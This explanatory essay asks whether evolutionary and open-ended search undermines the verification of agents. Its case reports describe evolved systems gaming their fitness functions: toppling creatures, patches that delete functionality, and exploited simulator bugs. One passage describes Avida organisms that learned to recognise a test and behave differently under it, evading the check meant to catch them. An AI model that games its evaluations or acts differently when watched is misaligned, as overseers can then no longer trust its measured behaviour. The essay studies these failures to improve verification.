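# Does evolutionary or open-ended optimization undermine verifiable agent behavior?

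## Evolutionary search, open-ended search and what it means to verify an agent

An evolutionary algorithm is a computer search that works much like animal breeding. It starts with one or more candidate solutions to a problem, makes altered copies of them, scores the copies automatically and keeps the better-scoring ones as parents of the next round. The candidates can be antenna shapes, electronic circuits, the weights of a neural network or the source code of a program. Many are agents, which are systems that choose actions based on what they observe, such as a robot controller or software that operates other software. Verifying an agent means establishing grounds for believing that it will behave as it should, which anyone who relies on it needs. When an agent is evolved, a designer writes the scoring method and the search finds an agent that scores well, so nobody has written the agent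 itself.

### One round of the loop

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) explains that any evolutionary process, in a cell or in a computer, needs replication, variation and selection. In a computer, replication means copying a piece of data, and variation means changing some of it at random. For selection, the designer usually writes a fitness function, which defines the automatic score the algorithm uses to decide which candidates to keep. To evolve a gait for a legged robot, for example, the designer might score each controller by how far the robot travels before it falls. An evaluator, which may be a physics simulator, a test suite or a few lines of code, runs each candidate and computes its score. A candidate can earn an undeserved score because the fitness function measures the wrong thing or because the evaluator has a bug.

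The simplest evolution strategy has one incumbent and one offspring per round (Gallego, 2026, *Metal-Sci*). Researchers write it (1+1), for one parent and one child. *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) sets out the textbook form, in which each candidate is a string of zeros and ones. The algorithm copies the incumbent x and flips each bit independently with a small probability p. The copy y replaces x if f(y) ≥ f(x), where f is the fitness function.

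Suppose the score is the number of ones, and the incumbent is 10110010, which scores 4. A copy with the fifth bit flipped, 10111010, scores 5 and becomes the new incumbent. If the next copy has its first bit flipped to zero, it scores 4 and is discarded. With enough repetitions, the string fills with ones. Suppose the designer also needed the last bit to stay at zero but never put that into the score. Nothing in the loop enforces this requirement, and a one in that place earns a point, so the search will eventually set the bit to one.

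The textbook algorithm accepts a child that ties with its parent, so a candidate can change a good deal while its score stays the same. Gallego's version accepts only a strict improvement. Both versions select on the score alone. Theorists study such a simple algorithm because, as *Fast Genetic Algorithms* (2017) notes, results for it often hold in similar form for more complicated evolutionary algorithms, including many that keep a larger population.

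### Evolution strategies

The (1+1) scheme discards a losing child and everything about it. Evolution strategies, in the sense now usual in machine learning, make use of the losers too. The method goes back to work that Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel began in the 1960s, and Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, scaled it up to deep neural networks that play video games and control simulated robots. The agent's behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, its parameters θ. In each round the algorithm draws n lists of random noise, ε₁ to εₙ, adds each of them to the current parameters at a scale σ, runs the n altered agents and records their scores, F₁ to Fₙ. Then it moves the parameters by an average of the noise, weighted by score:

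$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha \, \frac{1}{n\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i \, \varepsilon_i$$

α sets the size of the step. A random change that scored 10 counts five times as much as one that scored 2, and no single altered copy is kept after the round. The method raises the average score of a cloud of agents around θ, which Salimans and colleagues call a "Gaussian-blurred version of the original objective". Reinforcement learning, the more common way to train an agent on a reward, typically tries random variations in the agent's actions, whereas evolution strategies vary its parameters. For years most researchers assumed this could not work for models with billions of parameters. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used a slightly simplified form of the same update to fine-tune every parameter of language models with up to eight billion of them. They needed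 only 30 altered copies per round, where earlier work on far smaller models had used 10,000 or more.

### Evolution of code

Random changes work well on bit strings and lists of numbers but badly on programs, because most random edits to source code break it. A language model can be a better source of variation, since it can rewrite a program in ways that respect the syntax and follow the logic of the original. The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes how it evolves a population of programs. A language model produces modified versions of some of the better programs, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, runs each version and gives it a numerical score. The higher-scoring programs become the basis for the next generation.

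In practice the user divides the code into a part that may change and a part that may not. Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, illustrates this with the old puzzle of placing N equal circles in a square so that they are as large as possible. The changeable part is one function that proposes the centres of the circles. The fixed part, which Bérczi calls the harness, rejects malformed answers and calculates the largest radius those centres allow, which is the score. Bérczi advises mathematicians to think of the harness as "immutable mathematics", because changing it changes the meaning of the experiment, whereas changing the function changes the search strategy.

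The loop can also be as small as (1+1). In *Metal-Sci*, Gallego evolved GPU kernels, which are short programs that run on a graphics processor, for ten tasks in scientific computing. Each run started from a working kernel κ. A language model received the task description, the incumbent kernel and a report on the previous attempt, and wrote a new version. The harness compiled it, ran it on three problem sizes, checked the answers against a reference program and measured the speed. The score was

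$$S(\kappa) = \Big(\prod_{\sigma \in \Sigma} f(\kappa,\sigma)\Big)^{1/|\Sigma|} \cdot \prod_{\sigma \in \Sigma} \chi(\kappa,\sigma)$$

where Σ is the set of the three sizes, f is the speed as a fraction of what the hardware can reach, and χ is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. The left-hand factor is thus the geometric mean of the speeds, and a single wrong size brings the whole score to zero. Most tasks got ten rounds. This is a careful fitness function, as it rules out any trade of correctness for speed. It does so, however, only at the three sizes in Σ.

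### Open-ended search, novelty and archives

In the searches described so far, the designer knows what the search is for. Open-ended search is meant to keep producing new and different things without one fixed final goal. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) contrasts it with directed search, in which a formal objective reflects the desired outcome. The idea of open-ended search comes from artificial life, a field that studies lifelike processes in computers. Some of its experiments have no explicit fitness function, and small self-copying programs compete for memory and processor time much as organisms compete for food.

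Open-endedness had long lacked a precise meaning. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines it relative to an observer. The system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as designs, programs or successive versions of an agent. The observer studies the artifacts up to time t and tries to predict the one at a later time T, with expected error E[ℓ(t,T)]. The sequence is novel if, for an observer who stops learning at t, every later artifact is eventually followed by one that is harder to predict. It is learnable if seeing more of the history always makes a given future artifact easier to predict. The system is open-ended for that observer if the sequence is both novel and learnable.

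Two television sets show why the definition needs both conditions. One displays pure static. An observer soon learns the statistics of static, after which nothing on the screen is new in the relevant sense. The other switches at intervals to a random channel, so there is always something new, but the old channels don't help the observer predict the next one. Neither set is open-ended. The definition is also broader than the everyday sense of "open-ended" because it allows a fixed goal. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, as open-ended over the course of its training, although its goal never changed. The novelty condition is the one that complicates verification, because it in effect requires that artifacts become harder and harder to predict for an observer who stops studying the system.

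One way to get such behaviour is to reward novelty directly. In the novelty search of Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, a candidate's score is its distance from what has come before:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

The μᵢ are the k nearest neighbours of x in behaviour, taken from the current population and from an archive of earlier candidates that were novel when they appeared. Lehman and Stanley tested this on simulated robots in mazes with many dead ends that lead close to the exit. They described each robot's behaviour by the place where it stopped. In the harder of two mazes, novelty search found a solution in 39 of 40 runs. Selecting for closeness to the exit found one in 3 runs, about as often as random selection, which found one in 4. Novelty search did not use the goal to choose parents, but the experimenters still checked whether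 each robot had reached the exit to know when to stop, and they had picked a measure of behaviour in which reaching the exit counts as novel.

An archive can hold good solutions as well as odd ones. In MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) introduced in full in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, the user chooses a few features of interest and the algorithm divides their range into a grid. For robots, the features might be height and weight, with speed as the performance measure. The algorithm picks an occupied cell at random, mutates the robot in it, measures the offspring's height, weight and speed, and finds the cell that matches its height and weight. The offspring is placed there if the cell is empty or if it is faster than the robot already there. The result is a map of the fastest robot found for each combination of height and weight. Selection by score continues inside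 every cell, so a diverse archive alone does not remove the pressure on the fitness function. The user also has hundreds of products to check, where an ordinary search leaves one. AlphaEvolve, which evolves code, uses MAP-Elites or separate sub-populations, called islands, to keep its database of programs varied, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026).

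### Testing, formal verification and monitoring

Verification starts from a specification, a written statement of what a system must or must not do that is precise enough to check. The three main ways to check a system against its specification support quite different claims.

Testing means running the system on selected cases and judging the results. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Structured programming* that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". His reason was that a program has so many possible inputs that no sample comes near to covering them. One exception, as *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out, is a program with a finite set of inputs, which can be proved correct by trying them all. Testing can also support a statistical claim short of proof. If a system passes 3,000 cases drawn at random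 from the conditions it will meet, we can be 95 percent confident that it fails in fewer than about one case in a thousand. This assumes that nobody shaped the system to suit those particular cases.

Formal verification means proving that a system satisfies its specification in every case that a model of it allows. The form most relevant to agents is model checking, which Gordon (2000), in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, describes as determining whether a plan S satisfies a property P. The checker examines every state the plan can reach and either confirms the property or produces a counterexample. Gordon's running example has two planetary rovers and a lander. One rover is either collecting or delivering samples, the other is receiving or delivering, and the lander is transmitting, pausing or receiving. Together they have at most 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 joint states, and a computer can examine all of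 them to find out, say, whether a rover ever delivers samples while the lander is transmitting. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of agents. A confirmed property holds in every reachable state, including those no tester would have thought of. But the result covers only the property someone specified, and it applies to the real rovers only as far as the model resembles them.

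Monitoring compares the agent's behaviour in use with the specification, and raises an alarm or automatically blocks the agent when they differ. It covers real conditions, which neither a test set nor a model fully reproduces. It mostly establishes that the agent has committed no detectable violation so far. A monitor that can block actions can also guarantee that the agent will not commit certain violations in future, but only those the monitor can recognise before the harm is done.

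### Four ways in which search could undermine verification

The property checked may not be the one intended. Lehman and colleagues observe that researchers who evolve things in computers regularly discover they asked for something other than what they meant. Meeting the literal objective without doing what its author intended is usually called specification gaming. In an example from Ecoffet and colleagues, a robot vacuum punctures its own bag so that it can collect the same dirt again. All three methods of checking are exposed to this problem, since a proof of the wrong property can still be valid, and a monitor that looks for the wrong thing won't flag the failure. How serious the problem is for evolved agents depends on whether a separate and better specification exists for the final check, or whether the fitness function has to serve as both the search objective and the final specification.

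Test results may lose their value when the search has optimized against them. The statistical interpretation of a test depends on cases that had no influence on the system, but an evolutionary loop uses the cases to select candidates. This can inflate scores by chance alone. If a thousand candidates each have a 50% chance of getting any given question right, and all answer the same hundred questions, the best will score about 66, and the search will keep that one. The standard remedy is a held-out test, whose content and results stay out of the search until it has ended. A later study of evolved kernels, *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026), reserves one configuration for each task, runs only the final incumbent on it, and feeds none of the results back to the language model. The gap between the search score and the held-out score then measures how much the search score overstated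 performance. Formal verification avoids this problem because a property that holds in every reachable state does so regardless of how the candidate was produced.

Evolutionary search may produce a system that nobody can analyse. It favours tidy solutions over tangled ones only if the scoring rewards tidiness. Georgiev and colleagues report that when AlphaEvolve evolves programs that search for a mathematical object, those programs are not easy to interpret, though the object itself can still be studied. This suggests specifying whether the process or its result needs to be understood. Opacity hardly affects testing, which needs only inputs and outputs. It mainly hinders inspection by people, and proof when the system is too large or irregular for a checker to handle.

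Finally, a valid result may no longer hold after the agent changes. Gordon's agents keep adapting their plans after deployment, using evolutionary operators among other methods, and a proof about the old plan does not directly apply to the new one. After each change, the agents need reverification, a check that the property still holds, unless that kind of change provably preserves it. Self-evolving agents, which alter their own weights, memory, tools or code based on their results, raise the same problem on a larger scale. The problem does not arise for an evolved program that its makers freeze before use. Monitoring is least affected because it continues while the agent changes.

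None of these four problems is unique to evolution. Human programmers also misstate requirements, tune their work to a benchmark, write code that others cannot follow and ship updates that invalidate earlier checks. Evidence about evolved systems therefore needs to be assessed separately for each problem and compared with what happens when people build or train the same kind of system by other means.

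## Case reports: evolved solutions that scored well and missed the aim

Much of the evidence that evolutionary search finds solutions nobody wanted comes from the people who ran the experiments. For years they told these stories mainly at conferences and within research groups. Lehman and colleagues published a written collection in 2018 and a journal version in 2020. The organizers asked for anecdotes on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes, which cover the work of more than 50 researchers. The accounts are first-hand because everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author.

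The collection has four categories: misspecified fitness functions, exploited bugs, legitimate solutions that exceeded expectations, and results that resemble something in living nature. Legitimate solutions and biological parallels account for more than half of its headings, so it covers more than failures. Misspecified fitness functions and exploited bugs matter most for verification.

### Falling instead of walking

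In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved the bodies of virtual creatures, made of connected blocks, together with the small neural networks that drove their joints. He wanted the creatures to move across the ground, so he scored each one by its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. The early runs produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over. Some also somersaulted, which carried them further.

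Falling scored well because the measure counted horizontal movement whatever its cause. When a rigid tower with its centre of mass five metres up topples, that centre moves about five metres sideways, an average of half a metre per second over the ten seconds. A tower twice as tall scores twice as much, and neither needs to control its joints. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before scoring began, which used up the energy stored in its height.

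Peter Krcah later used a different simulator to evolve creatures that jump. The first score was the greatest height reached by the creature's centre of gravity. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground, but occasionally it produced a tall tower that never moved, since its centre of gravity was high from the start. Krcah therefore changed the score. If h_b(t) is the height of block b at time t, and b₀ is the block closest to the ground at the start, the new score was

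$$F = \max_t \, h_{b_0}(t)$$

A tower standing still now scored nothing, but some of the new creatures were extremely tall and scored nearly ten times higher than before. Anyone watching could see that each had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground, toppled head first and swung the foot high into the air. The foot was b₀, so the somersault counted as an enormous jump.

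The new formula is weak because it fixes which block counts before the creature moves. Measuring the lowest block at each moment and taking the maximum over time, max_t min_b h_b(t), would have given the somersault almost no credit, because some part of a toppling creature is always near the ground. This is easy to see after watching the somersault. Even this formula would depend on a sound simulator. In Sims's own jumping experiments, some creatures knocked the corners of two body parts together, which triggered an error in the collision code and threw them into the air.

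### The empty list

GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolution. The user supplies the program and a set of tests, at least one of which the program fails. The algorithm deletes, copies and rearranges pieces of the code, and a candidate's fitness depends on how many tests it passes. MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked whether the output was in sorted order, and GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list.

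The tests effectively required yᵢ ≤ yᵢ₊₁ for every pair of neighbouring numbers in the output. An empty list has no pairs, so it cannot break this rule. The tests did not check that the output contained the same numbers as the input, which sorting also requires. A formal checker given only the ordering rule would also have certified the empty list.

*Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013), a talk by one of GenProg's creators, gives several more examples. A small web server had a security hole in the function that receives data from users. Given five tests to satisfy, GenProg closed the hole by removing the function. Adding a sixth test was enough to obtain a high-quality repair. In another project, the tests compared a candidate's output file with a file of trusted answers. One candidate deleted the trusted file and output nothing. According to Lehman and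 colleagues, the comparison then gave the other candidates perfect scores too, so many apparently flawless programs appeared at once. In a third case, two pieces of test software interpreted an error code differently, and a program that always crashed counted as a pass.

The web server needed a better specification. The deleted file and the misread error code were faults in the evaluator, and more sorting or web-page tests would not have fixed them. Weimer recommends asking whether an empty program, an infinite loop, or a program that always crashes could pass any given test in such a system.

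### Errors in a simulator and a game

In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software for a system that stops aircraft on a runway. The incoming aircraft hooks onto a cable attached to two drums, and the software adjusts the braking pressure on the drums as the aircraft slows. The software has to handle aircraft of 4,000 to 25,000 kg without exceeding the limits of the brakes, the airframe or the pilot (Feldt, 1998, *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*).

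Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but nearly perfect controllers appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. He could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. The controllers were creating forces too large for the computer to store, which made the stored number roll over to zero. The simulator then recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot and gave a perfect score to a landing that would have destroyed both. Simulating more landings would not have helped, because the same calculation would have scored them. Feldt calls the evaluation environment "a single point of failure" because every program the search develops depends on it.

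In the second case, the error was in a commercial game, Q*bert, an old Atari title in which the player hops between platforms and scores points. A team at the University of Freiburg used a simple evolution strategy to train a neural network to play it, with the game's points as the score. The network found two bugs. In the first, which players already knew about, it lured an enemy into jumping off the platforms with it. It earned points for the kill without losing a life, so it could repeat the trick until time ran out. In the second, it completed the first level in a particular sequence, after which the game failed to move on. The platforms blinked and points accumulated for as long as the network kept moving. This raised the best known score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The original developers of Q*bert, who had written a different version, did not know of this bug.

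Whether the Q*bert result is a failure depends on what the score was for. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) make this distinction in *Specification gaming*, a DeepMind account that draws on about 60 examples. An exploit shows that an algorithm works well if the aim is to compare how well algorithms maximize a score, but it is a problem if the aim is to get the task done. In one of their reinforcement learning examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down. They place this at one end of a spectrum and AlphaGo's Move 37, which surprised Go experts and helped win the game, at the other. They also say there is no objective way to tell the two kinds of surprise apart.

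Krakovna and colleagues argue that the simulator cases are relevant to real systems, even though the real world has no simulator bugs. They say the underlying fault is a false assumption about the setting, which designers of real systems can make too. Someone who sets a program to optimize city traffic may assume, without thinking about it, that the traffic-routing software has no security holes.

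### Why a loophole is often easier to reach

Lehman and colleagues observe that exploiting a loophole is often simpler for evolution than achieving the intended result. A tall tower needs only large blocks, whereas a walking creature needs joints that move in a coordinated rhythm. Deleting a function takes one edit to a program, but repairing it may take several correct edits. An algorithm that selects on score alone tends to find the high-scoring solution that is easiest to reach, and once a candidate has a perfect score, there is no further pressure to improve.

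Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici's experiment with small wheeled robots shows the same tendency where the score was sound. The robots had two light sensors and two motors, and evolution set the strength of the connections between them. In a well-known design for steering such a robot towards a light, each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side. Evolution often produced robots that spun their way to the light instead. Analysis showed that the settings that cause spinning occupy a very large part of the search space, while the textbook design needs a delicate balance and occupies a tiny part. The spinning robots were also better in several respects, as they still worked at high motor speeds, coped with differences between individual robots and were less likely to get stuck in corners. So the tendency to find easily reached solutions does harm only when the score also rewards bad ones.

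One repair may not be enough, because closing a loophole moves the search to the next easiest solution, which may be another loophole. William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using their established energy model as the fitness function. The search placed all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists changed the model to forbid that, but the next run broke a different physical law, and they then ended the collaboration. Charles Ofria also had to try more than one repair when digital organisms behaved differently under test. Sims, however, did obtain creatures that moved by legitimate means once the known exploits were closed. Krakovna and colleagues give a reason to expect more difficulty in future, which is that a strong algorithm may exploit a slightly wrong specification in an intricate way that a weaker one would have missed.

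### How common such cases are

Such failures still occur, and an example in University of Tsukuba's *EC surprising us again* (2026) closely resembles those of the 1990s. A student used a standard genetic algorithm, a common kind of evolutionary algorithm, to evolve soft robots in simulation. The graph of the best score looked healthy, rising from a low start and then levelling off. The student's supervisor knew the task was tricky and asked for a video, which showed a robot using a bug in the physics simulation to fly away. The supervisor points out that such failures are easy to spot in robots, which people can watch, but could go unnoticed in more opaque problems. Commercial systems need precautions as well. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, lists ways a search may raise one part of a score and ignore the rest.

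These anecdotes show that evolved solutions can score well and miss the aim, but not how often they do. Lehman and the other organizers were looking for surprises and described their selection as "greatest hits". They had no count of the runs in which evolution produced what the experimenter wanted. People noticed the exploits in these stories and repaired most of them, but that record partly reflects how the stories were gathered, because an exploit that nobody notices cannot become an anecdote.

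The stories are better evidence about what detection requires. In each case, something other than the fitness score revealed the exploit. Someone watched the jumping creatures, someone read the programs that had passed by deleting the answers, and Feldt distrusted a success that came too quickly. In a geophysics project, evolution proposed underground rock layouts that scored very well on a standard criterion, but an expert immediately said that nobody with the smallest experience of seismic data could accept them. Independent checks can also verify a solution that people find baffling. For a signal-routing problem, Babak Hodjat's system evolved a program that seemed to contain too few rules to work. The team suspected a bug in the scoring, but when they ran the program on every possible input, it was right every time. It needed few rules because it relied on the order in which the software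 evaluated them.

Lehman and colleagues believe that surprises of this kind are routine, and that misspecified fitness functions are probably the most common way digital evolution surprises its practitioners. They explain that such surprises can go unpublished because authors usually report only their final, successful experiments and tend to regard a surprise as subjective or irrelevant to their research question. A lack of published exploits is therefore not good evidence that they are rare. So many practitioners have described exploits that most people who use these methods for long will probably encounter one. How many runs go wrong is unknown, and Lehman and colleagues suggest a future survey of how often researchers are surprised.

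*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) examined the repairs, or patches, that GenProg had produced for a standard set of 105 defects in real programs. GenProg's developers had reported repairing 55 of them. For 37 of the 55, none of the reported patches gave the right outputs even on the tests used to select them. Some of the test scripts had checked only that the program ended without reporting an error. Qi and colleagues found a correct patch for 2 of the 105 defects. Of the 110 patches that did pass the tests properly, 104 amounted to a single deletion of functionality, such as removing a block of code or making a function return early.

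This resembles the empty-list case on a much larger scale, and it weakens the impression that researchers usually catch such exploits. Several published papers had already analysed these patches, yet Qi and colleagues could find no earlier systematic check of whether they were correct. They also built Kali, a deliberately crude system that can only remove functionality. Kali found patches that passed the tests for 27 defects and correct patches for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg. When deleting code is so often enough to pass the tests, a sophisticated search has no advantage over a tool that only deletes.

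The same study gives little evidence that evolution in particular is to blame. RSRepair, a similar system that tries random changes without evolving them, showed the same pattern, with 37 of its 44 passing patches equivalent to a single deletion. Most of these programs initially failed only one test, so the evolutionary algorithm had no partial improvements to select and may have been doing little more than random search. Both systems accepted any patch that passed a weak set of tests.

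Qi and colleagues reran the GenProg searches that had produced incorrect patches, using corrected scripts and extra tests that exposed the faults, and got no patches at all. One likely reason is that GenProg could not make the changes needed to fix most of these defects. Getting no patch is still a clear improvement for anyone who has to rely on the output, because they are no longer misled by an incorrect one.

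GenProg's creators have since defended some of the deletions. In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) accept that a program can pass its tests without doing everything its users need, because tests are always a partial specification. But they argue that comparing each patch with the human programmer's fix is too strict. One patch removed a faulty loop from OpenLDAP, a directory server. The removal limited the numeric tags on requests to 127, but the server defines only 30, so in practice it behaved exactly as it did with the developers' own fix. Another patch closed a security hole in a web server but disabled some text replacements. The team replayed historical requests, including 12,000 that used the affected language, and found no statistically significant share of responses that differed by even one byte. These are fair examples of harmless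 deletion, but showing that they were harmless required information that the original tests did not contain, about which tags OpenLDAP uses and what the web server's visitors request.

Some researchers have made use of evolution's tendency to find loopholes. Marc Schoenauer and colleagues, who ran the geophysics project, called evolutionary algorithms "fitness function debuggers" in the title of a 1999 paper. *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (Feldt, 1999) proposed running evolution early in a software project to find out which inputs are difficult and what effect each requirement has. Feldt later concluded in a thesis that the evolved aircraft controllers showed little potential for real fault-tolerant software but did help to explore the problem and the trade-offs between requirements. Lehman and colleagues count this work among the origins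 of search-based software engineering, which uses such algorithms to test and improve software. A team can apply the idea to its own evaluator by running a search against a draft of it, inspecting candidates with suspiciously high scores, and fixing the faults before relying on any result. This will uncover only errors that raise a candidate's score. The team has to find errors that unfairly penalize good candidates by other means, because they give the search nothing to exploit.

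## Case reports: evolved systems that recognised the test or could not be explained

As a safeguard, Charles Ofria, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, added a separate check to a population of evolving programs and discarded any that failed it. Programs that behaved differently during the check came to dominate the population.

### Organisms that stopped replicating under test

Ofria works with Avida, an artificial-life system in which self-copying programs compete without an explicit fitness function. These programs, called digital organisms, receive numbers as input, and those that perform certain calculations on the numbers run their code faster, so they copy themselves sooner. Ofria was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates and wanted to isolate their growing robustness to harmful mutations. Gains in replication speed would have obscured this effect, so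 Ofria tried to prevent them.

Lehman and colleagues describe a system that paused each time a mutation occurred and measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment. It deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level at first but later began to rise.

Ofria eventually realised that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers, and that the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. Their measured replication rate was therefore zero, which was no faster than their parents' rate. In an earlier account in Discover magazine (2005), the organisms instead stopped processing the numbers, which would have cost them their speed bonus. In both accounts, the rate measured in the test did not apply outside it.

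The way the test filters mutants explains how this could happen. It deletes mutants that are faster whatever their input. Occasionally, a mutation produces an organism whose extra speed depends on the input. If that organism happens to be slow on the test's fixed numbers, it survives and then outbreeds its neighbours. Running the test a thousand times on each mutant would not have helped, because the inputs would have been the same each time.

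Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal environment, so that organisms could not recognise the test by a particular number. This helped, but replication rates still went up. The organisms used the randomness to perform the rewarded calculations only part of the time. One that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and the survivors replicated faster afterwards. The test ran only when a mutation occurred, so a mutant that passed once could leave exact copies that the system never tested.

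### What more tests would buy

A small calculation, offered purely as an illustration, shows why occasional behaviour is hard to remove by testing. Suppose an organism shows an unwanted trait with probability p on each occasion, in tests and in use alike, and that the occasions are independent. It passes n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If the trait's benefit in use is proportional to p, the organism's expected benefit is

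$$B(p) = p\,(1-p)^n, \qquad \frac{dB}{dp} = (1-p)^{n-1}\,\big[1-(n+1)p\big]$$

The benefit peaks at p = 1/(n + 1), where the derivative is zero. The benefit in the table is a fraction of what an organism would gain if it always showed the trait and never faced a test.

| Number of tests, n | Most favourable p | Chance of passing at that p | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
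| 9 | 0.1 | 39% | 0.039 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 37% | 0.0037 |

More tests make the trait rarer. An organism that showed it half the time would pass nine tests only once in 512 attempts, so selection favours organisms that show it less. The trait's expected benefit also shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of tests, which weakens the pressure to evolve it at all.

Yet the chance of passing at the most favourable p never falls below about 37%, however large n is. With 99 tests, the favoured organism still shows the trait in about 1% of uses. That rate may be acceptable if the trait is a slight gain in replication speed, but not if it is a fault in the software that stops an aircraft. The calculation also assumes that the organism behaves the same way in tests and in use. If it can distinguish the two, as Ofria's first organisms could, it can pass any number of tests and still show the trait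 every time in use.

Ofria's eventual repair tracked replication rates along each organism's lineage, without a separate test, and eliminated in real time any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors. This monitoring worked because it directly measured what Ofria wanted to prevent, in the place where it mattered, so an organism could not replicate faster without changing the measurement. Avida is also unusually well suited to monitoring because the experimenter can observe every replication, the system can delete an organism at once, and a brief burst of fast copying does no lasting harm.

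Both accounts come from Ofria, and neither gives the number of runs or the size of the increase. They show that a test can select for organisms that evade it, but not how easily this happens.

### Networks that ignored the food

A test's answers can also be predictable from a pattern that no single input reveals. In *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015) evolved small neural networks that had to learn during their lifetimes which foods were nutritious and which were poisonous. The researchers reassigned the foods at random each generation so that evolution could not build the answers into the networks.

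According to Lehman and colleagues, the team was surprised to find high-scoring networks that had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. The experiment had always alternated food and poison, so a network could score well by reversing its most recent result, eating one item and refusing the next, whatever the item was.

Testing these networks in new lifetimes, with newly assigned foods, would not have exposed the trick if the items still alternated. A held-out test has to change whatever feature of the search's own tests the candidate exploits, and the tester may not know what that feature is. Here the clue was the networks' structure, because a network with hardly any connections cannot store what it has learned about several foods.

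The team solved the problem by randomising the order. In the published design, a network meets all four of the season's foods once a day in random order, two of them nutritious and two poisonous. The order is still slightly predictable, because after a nutritious item, the next one that day is poisonous two times out of three. A network that ignored the food in front of it but knew the type of every earlier item that day would have chances of 1/2, 2/3, 2/3 and 1 of being right on the four items, an average of about 71%. The better of the two kinds of network that Ellefsen and colleagues compared had a median score of 0.94, on a scale where eating everything scores 0.5 and a perfect performance scores 1. Guessing from the order cannot explain that score. Calculating the most a network could score with a shortcut makes a high score much more convincing, but someone has to think of the shortcut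 first.

### A circuit that used the physics of its chip

Many exploits depend on an error in a simulator. Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, avoided simulation by testing every candidate on a real field-programmable gate array (FPGA). An FPGA is a chip with a grid of small logic cells that software can reconfigure. Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of the grid, and a string of 1,800 bits specified what each cell did and how it connected to its neighbours.

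The task was to tell a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one, ideally by outputting 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock, but Thompson provided neither a clock nor any outside component that could measure time, and many people thought the task could not be done under those conditions. A signal crosses a cell in a few nanoseconds, whereas the two waves repeat every 1 and 0.1 milliseconds.

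The search used a genetic algorithm with a population of 50. For each candidate, the equipment loaded the circuit onto the chip, played ten half-second tones in a new random order, and scored the difference between the average outputs for the two frequencies. After 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, the best circuit switched cleanly between the two voltages.

Thompson then tried to find out which parts of the circuit mattered. He first traced every path that could lead to the output, which eliminated about half of the cells and wires. He then searched for cells that he could "clamp", or hold at a constant output, without any loss of performance. All but 32 cells could be clamped together. Some of those 32 had no connected path to the output, but clamping them made the circuit less reliable. Clamping one of them degraded the circuit severely, although the result of its logic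 function was not sent anywhere. Thompson suggested that these cells might affect their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling.

Lehman and colleagues describe how evolved programs often fill up with junk code, which researchers can delete without changing what the program does. But removing the stray cells in Thompson's circuit would have broken it.

A formal check of the logical design would have made the same mistake. Such a check models each cell as a function from input bits to an output bit, and the wires as the only links between cells, so a cell with no path to the output cannot affect it. A checker could therefore prove that the circuit behaves the same without the stray cells, although on the actual chip it does not. The proof would be valid for the model, but the model leaves out interactions the circuit depends on.

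The logical model usually works because designers follow rules that make it accurate. In particular, they control when signals may travel round feedback loops, often with a clock, so that each cell has time to settle at a clear zero or one. Thompson imposed no such rules, and the evolved circuit was full of feedback loops. Its cells behaved as analogue components, with voltages that varied continuously over time.

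The logical model also leaves out temperature and differences between pieces of silicon. Thompson found that the circuit worked perfectly over the range of about 10°C to which the population had been exposed during evolution. Outside that range, with a 60-watt bulb near the chip or the laboratory windows open on a cool evening, the output for one of the tones briefly pulsed to the wrong level. Moving the best circuit to another region of the same chip lowered its score by about 7%.

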